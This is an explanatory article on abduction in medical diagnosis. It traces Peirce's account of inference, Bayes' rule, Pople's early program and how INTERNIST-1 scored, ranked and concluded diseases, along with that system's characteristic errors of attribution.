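# Abduction in medical diagnostic systems: how programs infer causes from symptoms, and why they struggle

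## What kind of inference is a diagnosis?

A medical diagnosis identifies the disease, or combination of diseases, that explains a patient's findings. A finding is any recorded fact about the patient, whether a symptom such as pain, a sign such as an enlarged liver, an item of history or a test result. Diseases produce findings, so the clinician has to reason backward from effects to causes. Logicians call this abduction, which means inference from observed facts to a hypothesis that, if true, would explain them.

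Researchers tried to make computers diagnose almost as soon as there were computers. Their most ambitious attempts from the 1970s to the 1990s were expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from an explicit store of specialist knowledge called a knowledge base. People built the knowledge bases of the early medical systems by hand, from statements such as "hepatitis can cause jaundice", often with a number for how frequent the connection is or how strongly the symptom points to the disease. *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation* (Lucas, 1997) names the classic examples: MYCIN for blood infections and meningitis, CASNET for the eye disease glaucoma, ABEL for disturbances of the salts and acidity of the blood, and INTERNIST-1 for the whole of internal medicine.

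### Rule, case and result

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction". His *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878) sorted reasoning into three kinds, using a short argument made up of a rule, a case and a result. Harry Pople, who worked on medical programs at the University of Pittsburgh, brought this scheme into artificial intelligence. His *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* (1973) argued that existing programs relied on deduction alone and that deduction was not enough for much of problem solving. Pople took an example from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch: all people with tuberculosis have bumps; Mr Jones has bumps; perhaps Mr Jones has tuberculosis. This inference is abductive, and rearranging its three statements gives the other two kinds.

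| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | With Mr Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and case | result | All people with tuberculosis have bumps, and he has tuberculosis, so he has bumps |
| Induction | case and result | rule | He has tuberculosis and he has bumps, so perhaps all people with tuberculosis have bumps |
| Abduction | rule and result | case | All people with tuberculosis have bumps, and he has bumps, so perhaps he has tuberculosis |

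*Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis* (Finin and Morris, 1989) restates the rule, case and result in logical notation. The rule is ∀x[P(x) → Q(x)], "everything that is P is also Q", the case is P(a), and the result is Q(a).

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. If the rule and the case are true, the result must be true. Abduction offers no such guarantee, because the rule that tuberculosis causes bumps doesn't exclude other causes, and Mr Jones may have insect bites. Logicians call the step from "P implies Q" and "Q" to "P" the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Magnani (2001), in *Conjectures and Manipulations*, makes the same point with pneumonia, which raises the white blood cell count. A patient with a raised count may have pneumonia or another condition that raises it.

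An exception is a finding that occurs in only one disease, which doctors call pathognomonic. Magnani, for example, treats a raised level of haemoglobin A2 as a sure sign of the inherited blood disorder beta-thalassaemia. Here the rule holds in both directions, so the inference from finding to disease is valid and the clinician doesn't have to choose between causes. Most findings, such as jaundice, fever and fatigue, have many possible causes, and a clinician who settles on one goes beyond what the evidence strictly supports.

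New information can undermine an abductive conclusion even when everything already known remains true, whereas adding premises never weakens a deductive one. If Mr Jones mentions that he has spent the past week camping beside a marsh, he still has the bumps and the rule about tuberculosis still holds, but the guess that he has tuberculosis becomes much less plausible.

Writing such rules into a program raises two complications. First, Finin and Morris point out that the rules have to be about causes. A car repair program might well contain the rule "if the engine knocks, the timing is bad", which is good advice to a mechanic, but run backwards it wrongly offers the knock as the explanation of the bad timing. The medical equivalent would be explaining a patient's hepatitis by his jaundice. Second, the word "all" is too strong, because hardly any disease produces a given finding in every patient.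 Pople acknowledged this, writing that the arrow in his diagnostic examples should be read as "could be caused by" and not "implied by". The absence of a finding is therefore usually only evidence against a disease, whereas it would rule the disease out if every patient with the disease had the finding.

### Generating, ranking and accepting

Philosophers have used "abduction" in two senses, and the difference matters for what a diagnostic program has to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Peirce placed abduction in the stage at which an inquirer comes up with hypotheses. The inquirer then uses deduction to draw testable consequences from them and induction to evaluate them. Most philosophers now use the word for something closer to the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) equates the modern sense with "inference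 to the best explanation", in which the explanatory merit of a hypothesis is a reason to believe it.

A diagnosis needs both, and it helps to divide the work into three tasks. Generating means producing the diseases that could account for the findings. Ranking means ordering them by how well they explain the findings or how probable they are. Accepting means deciding that the leading candidate is good enough to call the diagnosis, and stopping there. Generating and ranking produce a differential diagnosis, which is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order. Stanley and Nyrup's *Strategies in Abduction* divides the work a little differently. It separates the choice of which hypotheses to pursue from the estimate of how probable each one is, and stresses that a physician must also decide when to look for new hypotheses and when to stop looking.

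Listing possible diseases and ranking them can fail separately. A program may list the right disease but rank it ninth, or it may rank its candidates well when the right disease is not among them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had the second kind of failure in mind when he objected that inference to the best explanation may only deliver "the best of a bad lot". Clinicians run this risk whenever they diagnose by elimination, a method described in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982). If the illness must be X, Y or Z, and tests exclude X and Y, then it is Z, and the patient may be spared a dangerous or costly test to confirm it. The deduction is valid, so the risk is that the illness is something other than X, Y or Z.

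Magnani distinguishes selective abduction, which picks from existing hypotheses, from creative abduction, which conceives a new one. The physician who first recognised a disease and the findings it causes used creative abduction. Everyday diagnosis is selective, since the physician chooses from what Magnani calls an encyclopedia of stored diagnostic entities. The early programs were strictly selective, because they could not propose a disease that their builders had left out of the knowledge base.

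A diagnostic program chooses only among the diseases it has been given, and this restriction weakens one objection to abduction. Peirce gave abduction a logical form: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this cannot be how new ideas arise, since A already appears in the second premise. The objection has little force against a diagnostic program, because nobody expects the program to invent A. However, van Fraassen's worry that the true explanation may not be among those considered still applies.

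### Bayes' rule

Ranking calls for some measure of how good a candidate is, and the standard one is probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease D once a finding F is known:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

P(D) is the prior probability, the probability of the disease before taking the finding into account. P(F | D) is the probability of the finding in patients who have the disease, and P(F) is its probability in all the patients under consideration, with or without the disease. The result, P(D | F), is the posterior probability. It is easy to confuse with P(F | D), and doing so is a serious mistake.

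Suppose that 1 in 100 patients at a clinic has a certain disease, and that a test comes back positive in 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Of 2,000 patients, 20 have the disease and 18 of them test positive. Of the other 1,980, 99 also test positive. The posterior probability of disease after a positive result is therefore 18/117, or about 15%. This is up from 1% before the test, but a patient who tests positive still probably does not have the disease. At a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, 540 of 2,000 patients would have it and test positive, and 70 would test positive without having it, so the posterior probability would be about 89%.

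Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, a review of psychological research on diagnosis, report that people who skip this arithmetic judge how likely a disease is by how closely the patient resembles the typical case, and forget how common the disease is. If a patient looks equally like a case of disease A and a case of disease B, but A is much more common, the patient more likely has A. Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably only a minority of clinicians used Bayes' rule in daily practice.

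The rule does only one of the three jobs, which is to rank diseases that somebody has already proposed. It cannot propose diseases, and it cannot determine whether to accept a diagnosis, since whether 89% is enough depends on what happens if the diagnosis is wrong. Elstein and Schwarz report that clinicians find it hard to separate how likely a disease is from how bad it would be to miss it. They tend to overestimate the probability of serious but treatable diseases because they would hate to miss one.

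### Pople's 1973 program

Pople built a program that generated hypotheses by adapting theorem-proving methods meant for deduction. The theorem provers of the time worked backwards. To prove a statement, they looked for a rule with that statement as its conclusion, then tried to prove the rule's conditions. If no rule or fact applied to a condition, that line of proof failed. Pople instead kept the unproved statements as hypotheses. When the starting point is an observed finding and the rules describe causes, such a statement would explain the finding if it were true. Finin and Morris point out that ordinary backward proof starts from a goal in doubt, whereas abduction starts from a finding already accepted as true and looks for its explanation.

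Left like this, the method would produce far too many candidates, so Pople added a filter. The program took a candidate seriously only if it turned up in the backward searches from two or more findings, and the more findings a candidate accounted for, the higher it stood. He called the merging of searches "synthesis" and presented it as his version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis. (Later researchers worked out several stricter definitions of simplicity, which do not always agree.)

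In his worked example, a patient has chills and pain in the right upper abdomen, and the knowledge base contains five statements: chills could come from an inflammatory process in some organ; pain in a region could come from a process in an organ there; an abscess is an inflammatory process; the liver lies in the right upper abdomen; and jaundice could come from a process in the liver.

The program searches back from the chills to some inflammatory process in some organ, and from the pain to some process in some organ in the right upper abdomen. Because both searches end at an unidentified process in an unidentified organ, the program merges the two and assumes that a single process causes both findings. That process must be inflammatory, and the organ must be in the right upper abdomen. The only inflammatory process in the program's knowledge base is an abscess, and the only organ it lists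 in that location is the liver, so it concludes that the patient has a liver abscess. Neither finding could have led to this conclusion alone, since the chills indicate the inflammation and the pain indicates the location.

The next step is deduction. If there is a process in the liver, there may be jaundice, so the physician can look for it and use the result in another round of inference. McCulloch had said much the same of human diagnosticians, who usually decide on a diagnosis "by finding some other observable sign".

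The demonstration is neat but very small. If the knowledge base also included the gallbladder, which lies in the same region and often becomes inflamed, the program would have a second explanation just as good as the first. Pople knew that his method would not in general give a unique answer, and that the competing explanations would then have to be told apart. Checking for jaundice, as he proposed, would not help much here. Under his own rule, any process in the liver can cause jaundice, so finding it would support a liver abscess no more than any other liver disease, and not finding it would exclude nothing.

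The filter can also exclude the correct diagnosis. Merging was the program's only way of generating hypotheses, so it could not propose a disease that produced only one finding. And if a patient had two unrelated diseases, each responsible for one finding, the program would search for a single cause of both.

### How physicians arrive at hypotheses

While Pople was working on his programs, psychologists and physicians were studying how doctors diagnose. Arthur Elstein and his colleagues published the best-known study in 1978. In the same year, Jerome Kassirer and Anthony Gorry published an analysis of recordings of experienced physicians taking a history from a simulated patient. Pople's 1982 chapter quotes both at length. Both found that physicians form one or more working hypotheses early in the interview, when they know very little, and use them to decide what to ask next, rather than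 collecting the facts first and interpreting them afterwards. Elstein's group explained this by the limits of memory and search. "What is the patient's illness?" is an open question with no obvious place to stop, whereas a person can work through "is it X, Y or Z?"

A hypothesis also changes how strongly a finding counts as evidence. Pople's example is a blood test for hepatitis B surface antigen, a protein of the virus. Many healthy people carry the virus, so a positive test does not ordinarily imply disease. But if a patient has serious liver disease and the physician is already considering various kinds of liver inflammation, the same result may establish the cause.

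Medical students turned out to reason in the same way as experts, who simply had better hypotheses, as Schmidt and Mamede (2020) recount in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. This disappointed researchers who had hoped to find a teachable method in the experts' early hypotheses. Success on one case also did not predict success on another, even within a single specialty, which is hard to reconcile with a general diagnostic skill but easy to explain if success depends on knowledge of the particular diseases. Elstein and Schwarz add that experts often recognise the pattern in familiar cases without explicitly testing hypotheses, and generate and test them when a case is difficult. The importance of knowledge encouraged the builders of expert systems, since knowledge was what they proposed to supply.

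A physician who starts with the wrong hypothesis may dismiss findings that do not fit as red herrings, or never ask the question that would expose the mistake. Pople cites studies in which people held on to their first formulation against overwhelming evidence. Elstein and Schwarz note that nobody had established how often this leads to a wrong diagnosis, but they believed that expert reasoning is right in the majority of cases.

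Pople concluded that a physician who already has the right differential diagnosis, or list of possible diseases, seldom needs a consultant. Yet most diagnostic programs of his day took the list as given and helped the physician choose from it. The hard cases are those in which nobody is sure what the list should be, often because the patient has two or more diseases at once and their findings are mixed together. INTERNIST-1, which Pople's group developed at Pittsburgh, had to draw up the list itself.

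## How did INTERNIST-1 get from findings to a ranked list of diseases?

INTERNIST-1 combined a very large store of medical facts with simple arithmetic. Jack Myers, who led the medical side of the project, stepped down as chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh in 1970. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he recalls being troubled by two problems in diagnosis. Internal medicine had become too large for any one person to know, and busy doctors often missed an unusual disease because it did not occur to them, even when they knew the relevant facts. He thought a computer's memory could solve the first problem and might help with the second.

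Myers began by talking through dozens of published cases, explaining at each step why he suspected one disease and not another, and Pople wrote programs to imitate him. The first version included the anatomy and the chains of bodily causes that Myers had used in his explanations. It was slow and often got stuck in loops. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) attributes these problems to the program's search for a single explanation of all the findings. The running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and the search never settled on an answer if the patient had two independent diseases or one irrelevant finding. The group therefore dropped most of the causal detail and linked findings directly to diseases.

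### The knowledge base

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base that, after 15 person-years of work, held over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. Each profile listed the findings that can occur in one disease. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, had more than 70 entries, from the patient's age and sex to the appearance of liver tissue under the microscope.

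Volunteers, many of them medical students, drafted the profiles. According to Miller, each one took two to four weeks of full-time work and usually meant reading 50 to 250 journal articles. A finding could go in only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. Myers then led a seminar that went over the draft. When the program got a case wrong, he looked for gaps in the profiles, but he filled them only from the literature and never just to fix that case. Gaps mattered because the program treated every profile as complete, so any finding a patient had that was missing from a disease's profile counted against that disease.

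The program represented medical judgement with three numbers. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly a finding should lead a physician to consider a particular disease as its explanation. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease have the finding. Both were specific to a disease, so jaundice could have different values in different disease profiles. Import, from 1 to 5, measured how much a finding needed explaining, regardless of which disease the patient had. Massive enlargement of the spleen had an import of 5, and loss of appetite had an import of 1.

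The program converted these numbers into points:

| Value | Evoking strength: points if the finding is present and on the profile | Frequency: points if it is on the profile but absent | Import: points if it is present but not on the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to suggest any disease: +1 | – | – |
| 1 | Disease is a rare cause of the finding: +4 | Rare in the disease: −1 | Usually unimportant: −2 |
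| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances: +10 | In a substantial minority of patients: −4 | Can often be ignored: −6 |
| 3 | Disease is the most common cause, but not the overwhelming one: +20 | In about half of patients: −7 | Of medium importance: −10 |
| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause: +40 | In a substantial majority: −15 | Can only rarely be disregarded: −20 |
| 5 | Finding occurs only in this disease: +80 | In essentially all patients: −30 | Must have an explanation: −40 |

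Frequency was a rough version of P(F | D), and evoking strength was a rough version of the reverse, P(D | F). The program had no separate prior probabilities because evoking strength reflected how common a disease was. A rare disease, for example, causes few cases of jaundice. Pople warned against reading evoking strength strictly as a probability, and the program added points where Bayes' rule would multiply probabilities. Myers and other senior clinicians supplied most of the evoking strengths from their own judgement, and the frequencies came from published cases. Pople called even the frequencies largely subjective, because reports of the same disease varied so much.

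The knowledge base also held about 2,600 links between diseases. A link could record that one disease causes, precedes or predisposes to another, or that two diseases tend to occur together for unknown reasons. A few important intermediate states, meaning bodily disturbances that lie between a disease and its findings, had their own profiles as if they were diseases. One was raised pressure in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver. About 6,500 other entries related findings to one another, so that the program did not, for instance, ask about menstrual periods when the patient was a man.

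### Scoring a disease

The physician began a consultation by typing in the findings the patient had and those the patient was known not to have, using the program's fixed vocabulary. For each finding that was present, the program looked up the diseases whose profiles included it, using an index built from the profiles that listed diseases by finding. Findings with an evoking strength of 0 were too common to bring up a disease this way. The program then had a master list of diseases that could each explain at least one of the patient's findings.

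For each disease on the master list, the program kept four lists of findings:

- findings that were present and on the disease's profile;
- findings on the profile that the patient was known not to have;
- findings that were present but not on the profile;
- findings on the profile about which the program had no information.

The first three lists determined the score, and the fourth supplied the questions that the program might ask next.

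The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis shows how the scoring worked. Suppose a patient has jaundice, loss of appetite, spider angiomata (small spider-shaped clusters of blood vessels in the skin) and a blood level of 120 to 400 of SGOT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells. The patient is not a chronic alcoholic and has no fever. The patient also has one finding that is not in the profile, and we assume its import is 3.

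| Finding | Status | Weight that applies | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | Present | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Spider angiomata | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| SGOT 120 to 400 | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Loss of appetite | Present | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Chronic alcoholism | Absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Fever | Absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| One other finding | Present, not on the profile | Import 3 (assumed) | −10 |
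| **Total** | | | **−15** |

A finding can change a disease's score by very different amounts depending on whether it is present or absent. Fever would have added only 1 point to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, because so many diseases cause it, but its absence subtracts 15, because most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have it. If the patient had been a chronic alcoholic, the 15-point penalty for the absence of alcoholism would have become a 10-point gain. That 25-point difference equals the total from the four findings that are present.

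The points roughly double from one step of a scale to the next. Pople explains that the people assigning the weights intended this, with two findings of evoking strength 4 equal to one of 5, and two of strength 3 equal to one of 4. Eight findings of strength 2 are therefore worth as much as a single finding of strength 5, which occurs in only one disease. Pople acknowledged that the volume of minor findings sometimes led the program towards the wrong group of diseases while it set aside an important and specific finding.

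### Deciding which diseases compete

Sorting diseases by score is not enough to produce a differential diagnosis, because two diseases near the top may be rival explanations of the same findings, or they may explain different findings and both be present. Myers's example is that the program should compare a heart disease with other heart diseases and not with brain diseases, since a patient may have one of each.

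The designers first hoped to group diseases in a fixed hierarchy, from broad headings such as liver disease down to individual diseases. This failed because each disease could have only one place in the hierarchy. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, affects both the liver and the lymph nodes. Alcoholic hepatitis can look like obstructed bile flow in one patient and like massive destruction of liver cells in another.

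The rule that replaced the classification depended only on the patient's findings. Two diseases were competitors if together they explained no more of those findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the program treated them as possibly both present.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine, spider angiomata, a cough and chest pain. Hepatitis explains the first three findings. A gallstone in the bile duct explains only the jaundice and dark urine. Hepatitis and the gallstone together explain no more than hepatitis does alone, so they are competitors. Pneumonia explains the cough and chest pain. Hepatitis and pneumonia together explain all five findings, more than either does alone, so the patient may have both.

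Miller and colleagues call this rule "remarkably powerful yet simple", but concede that its groups did not always resemble those of a clinician. For example, suppose the same patient also has itching, which is on the gallstone's profile but not on those of the other diseases. Hepatitis and the gallstone now explain three findings each and four together, so the program no longer treats them as competitors, although a physician would probably still want to choose between them.

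Diseases that affect the whole body had such long profiles that they could explain many findings, which gave them an advantage over diseases of a single organ. The developers therefore divided some of them into parts. For example, the kidney disease that lupus causes had its own profile, so the program could compare it with other kidney diseases. A special type of link connected it to lupus as a whole.

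### Asking questions and reaching a conclusion

After finding the competitors of the top-ranked disease, the program concluded that the patient had that disease if its score was at least 90 points ahead of theirs. The designers chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. The program also concluded the diagnosis at once if the top-ranked disease had no competitors. In the example above, the itching could therefore have led the program to diagnose whichever liver or bile duct disease was ahead.

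If the lead was too small, the program asked for more findings, choosing its questions according to how close the other diseases' scores were. When the nearest competitor was 46 to 89 points behind, the program pursued the leader by asking about findings with a high evoking strength for that disease, since one or two of these might make the lead large enough. When five or more diseases lay within 45 points of the top, it tried to rule some out by asking about findings that nearly all patients with those diseases have, because each absent finding would lower a disease's score by 15 or 30 points. When only two to four diseases were that close, it tried to discriminate between them by asking questions whose answers would separate their scores.

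INTERNIST-1 started with the cheapest and safest questions, asking all the useful questions about the patient's history and then about the physical examination before it moved on to laboratory tests. It left the most expensive and dangerous tests until last. It asked a few questions at a time and then rescored every disease. A different disease might then be in the lead, with a different set of competitors, so the program often switched from one problem to another.

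The absolute score played no part in the decision. Alcoholic hepatitis, with its score of −15, would still win if its nearest competitor stood at −105 or lower. Relying on the gap helps when the patient also has an unrelated disease. Suppose that disease causes a finding with an import of 5. None of the competing liver diseases explains the finding, so each loses 40 points and the gaps between them do not change. A program that required a minimum score might miss the liver disease because of those lost points.

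Relying on the gap also let the program diagnose by elimination, because it accepted the leading disease once the answers had lowered the scores of all its competitors far enough. Pople considered this one of the program's great strengths. But it also exposed the program to van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" objection, that the best of the available explanations may still be wrong. INTERNIST-1 could not evaluate its own choice of competitors, and Miller and colleagues estimated that its knowledge base covered only 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

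After concluding a diagnosis, the program removed every finding on that disease's profile and started again with the rest. This let it diagnose several diseases in one patient, but also caused its most frequent kind of error, attributing findings to the wrong disease. Diseases linked to the one it had just concluded received a bonus of 20 points times the frequency value of the link. For example, after concluding alcoholic hepatitis, the program gave micronodal cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that often follows it, 60 points, or two-thirds of the lead cirrhosis would need to be concluded as well.

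Sometimes the program ran out of useful questions before any disease had a sufficient lead. If it was pursuing a single leading disease, it relaxed the 90-point requirement and concluded that diagnosis. Otherwise it deferred the decision, set the relevant findings aside and worked on another problem, because solving that one might help with the first. It stopped when no remaining finding had an import above 2. It could not withdraw a diagnosis, even if later answers contradicted it.

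### A complete run

Miller and colleagues print the transcript of a 1969 case, in which a woman over 55 had jaundice, an enlarged liver and a swollen abdomen. The user entered 50 findings as present and 15 as absent. The program ranked chronic active hepatitis first and found one close competitor, primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the small bile ducts, so it began trying to tell the two apart.

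The program asked for the level of cholesterol in the blood, since a high level would favour biliary cirrhosis and a low one hepatitis, but the published case did not give it. It then asked about fatty deposits in the skin and abnormal red blood cells known as target cells, and the patient had neither. Next it asked about the kidneys before asking about one of the urine tests for liver disease, because kidney failure can make that test unreliable. With these answers it concluded that the patient had chronic active hepatitis.

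After the program set aside the findings explained by hepatitis, the fluid in the woman's abdomen ranked first. It had its own profile and had received a bonus for its link with hepatitis, and the program concluded it without further questions. Hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, then ranked first, but without the required lead. The only useful question left was about the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and nobody had taken a sample, so the program relaxed its requirement and concluded the diagnosis. The user ended the run there because the program had covered all the major diagnoses. Otherwise it would have looked for causes of the woman's arthritis and pleurisy.

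Miller puts a typical session at 60 to 90 minutes, including the time to translate the case into the program's vocabulary. Pople admitted that in complex cases the program often started with a wholly inappropriate group of diseases and could spend a long time on them. He said this rarely led to a false conclusion, because the program changed focus so readily as answers came in.

### A test against an absolute threshold

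Sherman's MIT master's thesis, *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects* (1981), compared INTERNIST's method with the Present Illness Program's, which researchers at MIT and Tufts University had developed for kidney disease. The Present Illness Program also scored diseases by their findings, but it judged each disease separately, without considering its lead over the others. It added up the weights of the findings, from −1 to +1, and divided the total by the highest score possible for that disease. It then averaged the result with the fraction of the patient's known findings that the disease explained. To be accepted, a disease needed more than 0.8 on the first measure and more than 0.5 on the average.

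The two original programs covered different areas of medicine, so Sherman wrote new versions of both and gave them knowledge of the same 50 syndromes, birth defects of the skeleton and the hormone system. He ran them on 35 cases from hospital records and the medical literature. INTERNIST concluded the correct syndrome in 34 cases and reached no conclusion in one. The Present Illness Program concluded the correct syndrome in 30, reached no conclusion in four, and concluded a wrong syndrome in two, in one of which it also concluded the correct one.

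The difference was not statistically significant. INTERNIST did better in all four cases where the programs differed, but if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still do better in all four one time in eight. The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. In both cases where the Present Illness Program reached a wrong conclusion, another syndrome scored almost as high as the winner, so INTERNIST would have kept asking questions. In the three cases where only the Present Illness Program reached no conclusion, it was already investigating the correct syndrome. Stray or missing findings, which are common in birth defects, had kept that syndrome's score below the threshold, but its lead over the competitors was wide enough for INTERNIST to reach a conclusion.

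Neither program solved the remaining case, a child with an underdeveloped thyroid gland. Both were investigating the right group of thyroid disorders but lacked the laboratory results to choose among them. The physician had not ordered the tests because all the disorders in the group had the same treatment. Neither program had any information about treatment, so neither could determine that the diagnosis was already precise enough.

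INTERNIST's scoring method did better than the Present Illness Program's only at deciding when to accept a diagnosis. The two methods ranked the correct syndrome about equally well after the initial findings, at an average position of 1.9 for INTERNIST and 1.8 for the Present Illness Program. When Sherman gave every finding the same import, the correct syndrome changed position in only 11 of the 35 cases, and never by more than one place. He thought import might matter more in internal medicine, where patients tend to have fewer unexplained findings.

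The Present Illness Program was much better at generating candidates. In INTERNIST, almost any finding in a disease's profile could make that disease a candidate, whereas the Present Illness Program responded only to a few findings that its builders had chosen as triggers. After the initial findings, INTERNIST was considering an average of 23.4 syndromes, of which a physician judged 17.0 inappropriate. The Present Illness Program was considering an average of 5.4, with 1.5 judged inappropriate. Its list omitted the correct syndrome in only one case, and the program added it after two questions.

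INTERNIST also asked more questions than the Present Illness Program, averaging 15.4 against 9.7 in the cases that both solved. This was partly because it had to establish one syndrome's lead over its competitors, and partly because it asked questions in groups. When it rescored the syndromes after every answer, it needed fewer questions to put the correct one in first place, and the remaining difference between the programs was not statistically significant. Replacing INTERNIST's discriminating questions with questions meant to rule syndromes out added an average of 6.8 questions per case, and replacing them with questions meant to confirm the leader added 13.4.

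Pople took these results as support for comparing rival diseases instead of judging each on its own, though he noted that Sherman's version used neither INTERNIST-1's code nor its knowledge base. A larger limitation is that Sherman chose birth defects partly because they usually occur singly, so neither program had to handle several diseases in one patient. The comparison therefore could not test how well INTERNIST distinguished competing diseases from coexisting ones, or whether it was right to remove a finding as soon as it concluded one disease that could explain it.

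## Why did INTERNIST-1 credit findings to the wrong disease?

INTERNIST-1 counted a disease as explaining every finding on its profile, whether or not the disease could have caused that finding in the patient. This problem became clear in 1982, when Miller and colleagues ran the program on 19 conference cases from 1969. A conference case is a difficult published case with a confirmed diagnosis, discussed by an expert who has not been told what it is. The developers chose only cases whose major diagnoses all had profiles, so no failure could be due to a missing disease. They then sorted the reasons for the program's mistakes into eight types.

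| Part at fault | Type of error |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base | A finding missing from a profile or from the vocabulary |
| Knowledge base | An incorrect entry, such as a wrong evoking strength |
| Knowledge base | No knowledge of anatomy |
| Knowledge base | No measure of how severe a finding or disease process is |
| Program | No reasoning about time |
| Program | Misleading scores |
| Program | No overall view of a complicated illness |
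| Program | A finding attributed to the wrong cause |

Attribution means assigning a finding to a cause. Wrong attribution was the most common type of error, with six instances, and the developers called it the program's "greatest failing". They listed it as a fault of the program, but by their own explanation the disease profiles were at least as much to blame.

Omissions were easier to repair, since Myers found that running case after case revealed many of them. Until someone noticed it, though, an omission could also lead to a wrong attribution. The omitted finding stayed on the patient's list after the program had concluded the right disease, so the program looked for a second disease to explain it.

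### Causes mistaken for effects

The patient in case 17-1969 had low blood potassium. INTERNIST-1 diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that liver disease can cause, and attributed the low potassium to it. But low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy in someone whose liver is failing. Something else had lowered the potassium, and the program should have searched for that cause.

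INTERNIST-1 could credit a finding to a disease that did not cause it because its disease profiles listed predisposing factors together with the findings the disease produces, without distinguishing them. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, includes both chronic alcoholism and jaundice. Both are evidence for the disease, but the disease causes only the jaundice. Under the program's rules, concluding that a patient had alcoholic hepatitis would still mark the patient's alcoholism as explained.

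For scoring, it hardly matters whether a finding is a cause or an effect of a disease. If low potassium makes encephalopathy more likely, then encephalopathy also makes low potassium more likely, so a list of associations is good enough. But explanation goes only from cause to effect, as in Finin and Morris's example of the knocking engine. Marking the alcoholism as explained would usually do little harm, because a physician doesn't expect a disease to account for a patient's drinking. Marking the low potassium as explained was more serious, because its cause might have been treatable.

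Pople describes a harder case, in which the disease can cause the finding but only through another condition. Raised pressure in the portal vein, called portal hypertension, can force blood into the veins of the oesophagus, which swell into varices. If the varices burst, the patient vomits blood. The program's profile for portal hypertension listed varices and vomited blood as separate entries. A patient without varices must be vomiting blood for some other reason, but the program could not make one entry depend on the other.

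Suppose vomited blood has an evoking strength of 2 for portal hypertension and an import of 4, and varices have a frequency of 3. If a patient vomits blood and is known not to have varices, portal hypertension gains 10 points for the blood and loses 7 for the absent varices, a net gain of 3 points. A physician who knew the mechanism would treat the blood as unexplained, which would subtract 20 points instead of adding 10 and bring the total to −27. The 30-point difference is a third of the lead the program needed to conclude a diagnosis.

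Pople thought the error could do damage even when the diagnosis was right. A patient with portal hypertension might be bleeding from a stomach ulcer. Once the program had diagnosed portal hypertension, it would treat the bleeding as explained and might never look for the ulcer.

### One disturbance counted several times

The scores also went wrong when several findings came from the same disturbance. For example, bilirubin is a yellow pigment that the liver clears from the blood. When bilirubin that the liver has already processed (conjugated bilirubin) builds up in the blood, it usually passes into the urine as well. A physician who knows the blood test result therefore learns little from the urine test, but INTERNIST-1 awarded points for both.

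In the published profile for alcoholic hepatitis, conjugated bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine each have an evoking strength of 2, worth 10 points. Jaundice, the same pigment showing in the skin, adds 4 points, as does dark urine. One disturbance can therefore add 28 points to the disease's score, while a finding most commonly caused by the disease adds only 20.

Miller and colleagues note that this repetition gave a disproportionate advantage to the most common explanation. If a common disease gets 20 points for bilirubin in the blood and a rarer rival gets 10, a urine test with the same weights doubles the common disease's lead from 10 points to 20, although it adds almost no new evidence. A rare disease could therefore lose because the hospital had run more tests for the same thing.

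### What a profile left out

In case 23-1969, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. INTERNIST-1 diagnosed a hepatoma, a cancer of the liver, but the cause was pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Either organ can press on the stomach if it swells. The pancreas lies behind the stomach and the liver lies mostly above it and to the right, so the direction of the pressure helps to tell them apart. INTERNIST-1 could not use this clue because it had no representation of where organs lie.

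The developers had deliberately left anatomy out when they simplified their first program. Myers defended the decision by arguing that physicians consider anatomy and bodily mechanisms in only a minority of diagnostic problems. A physician knows that the liver lies just under the right side of the diaphragm, but seldom has to think about it. That may be true of everyday practice, but conference cases are meant to be difficult, and some specialists depend on anatomy all the time. Neurologists, in Miller's example, work out where in the nervous system the damage lies before asking what caused it.

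Two failures in the evaluation occurred because INTERNIST-1 handled severity poorly. One involved a low potassium level. The other involved disseminated vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels throughout the body, where the program could not take account of how badly the disease had affected an organ system. The program's vocabulary did include degrees for some findings, such as three ranges for the liver enzyme SGOT and slight, moderate and massive enlargement of the liver. But someone had to create each degree as a separate finding, and the program had no general way to compare the strength of a cause with the size of its supposed effect. Such a comparison would show, for example, that a condition that lowers potassium slightly is a poor explanation for a dangerously low level.

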